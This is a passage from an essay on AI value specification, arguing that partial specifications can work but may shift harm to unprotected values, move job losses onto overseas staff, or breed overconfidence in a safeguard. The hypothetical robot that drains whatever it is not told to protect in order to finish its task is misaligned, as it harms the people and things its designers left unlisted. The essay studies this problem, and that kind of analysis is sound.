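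The problem about facts and values seems to imply that children can't learn right from wrong from what people say and do, yet that is largely how they learn it. Berlin's point is stronger, and it does rule out a single number that ranks every outcome, but a partial specification doesn't need one. An AI could follow a rule against reducing either liberty or equality without knowing how to weigh one against the other. It would only need to recognize when it couldn't avoid reducing one of them, and it could then ask people to decide.

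The problem of changing meanings is about speed as well as logic. According to the paper's February 2026 version, regular updates only produce "a moving trap". That is a serious problem if an AI changes the world faster than people can revise its instructions, but if the AI is slower, people can keep up, much as they do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of repeated correction.

*The Specification Trap* describes its result as a ceiling on what specification can achieve and doesn't call specification useless. Neither paper rules out a partial specification that protects most of what people agree on. Their conclusions also make the equivalence claim harder to defend. If a neutral-seeming objective needed as much knowledge as a complete specification, and a complete specification were impossible, no neutral-seeming objective could work. Yet some have worked, at least in small worlds.

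### When a partial list makes things worse

Protecting some of the things people value can lead a robot to take more from the rest. Suppose there are four attributes with 10 units each and nothing to spare, and the robot's task requires another 10 units in the two attributes it knows about. With no protection, it might take 5 units from each of the other two, leaving them worth √5 + √5, or about 4.5. If the designers protect one of these two, the robot has to take all 10 units from the other, leaving the pair worth only √10, or about 3.2. If value were logarithmic instead, the loss would again have no limit.

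A rule against harming one group can shift the harm to others. If a company tells its AI to cut costs without dismissing anyone in the country where it is based, every job loss will fall on its staff abroad. The AI obeys the rule, but those staff are worse off than they would have been without it. Designers can reduce the danger by limiting how much the AI may take in total or by allowing it to fail. If a robot may report that it can't find 10 units without harming something, it doesn't have to take them from whatever is unprotected.

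A partial specification can also make people overconfident. The recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example created real value at first, so a trial would have encouraged the company to rely on it more. If a language model correctly answers a thousand everyday questions about right and wrong, people may likewise come to trust it before anyone has tested it on unusual cases.

Suppose a company runs an AI on 100 tasks a day and, on average, one of them causes an accident. The company then adds a safeguard that prevents 90% of accidents. It can now expect one accident every ten days if it keeps to 100 tasks a day, but two accidents a day if it feels safe enough to run 2,000. The safeguard reduces the number of accidents only if the company increases its use of the AI less than tenfold.
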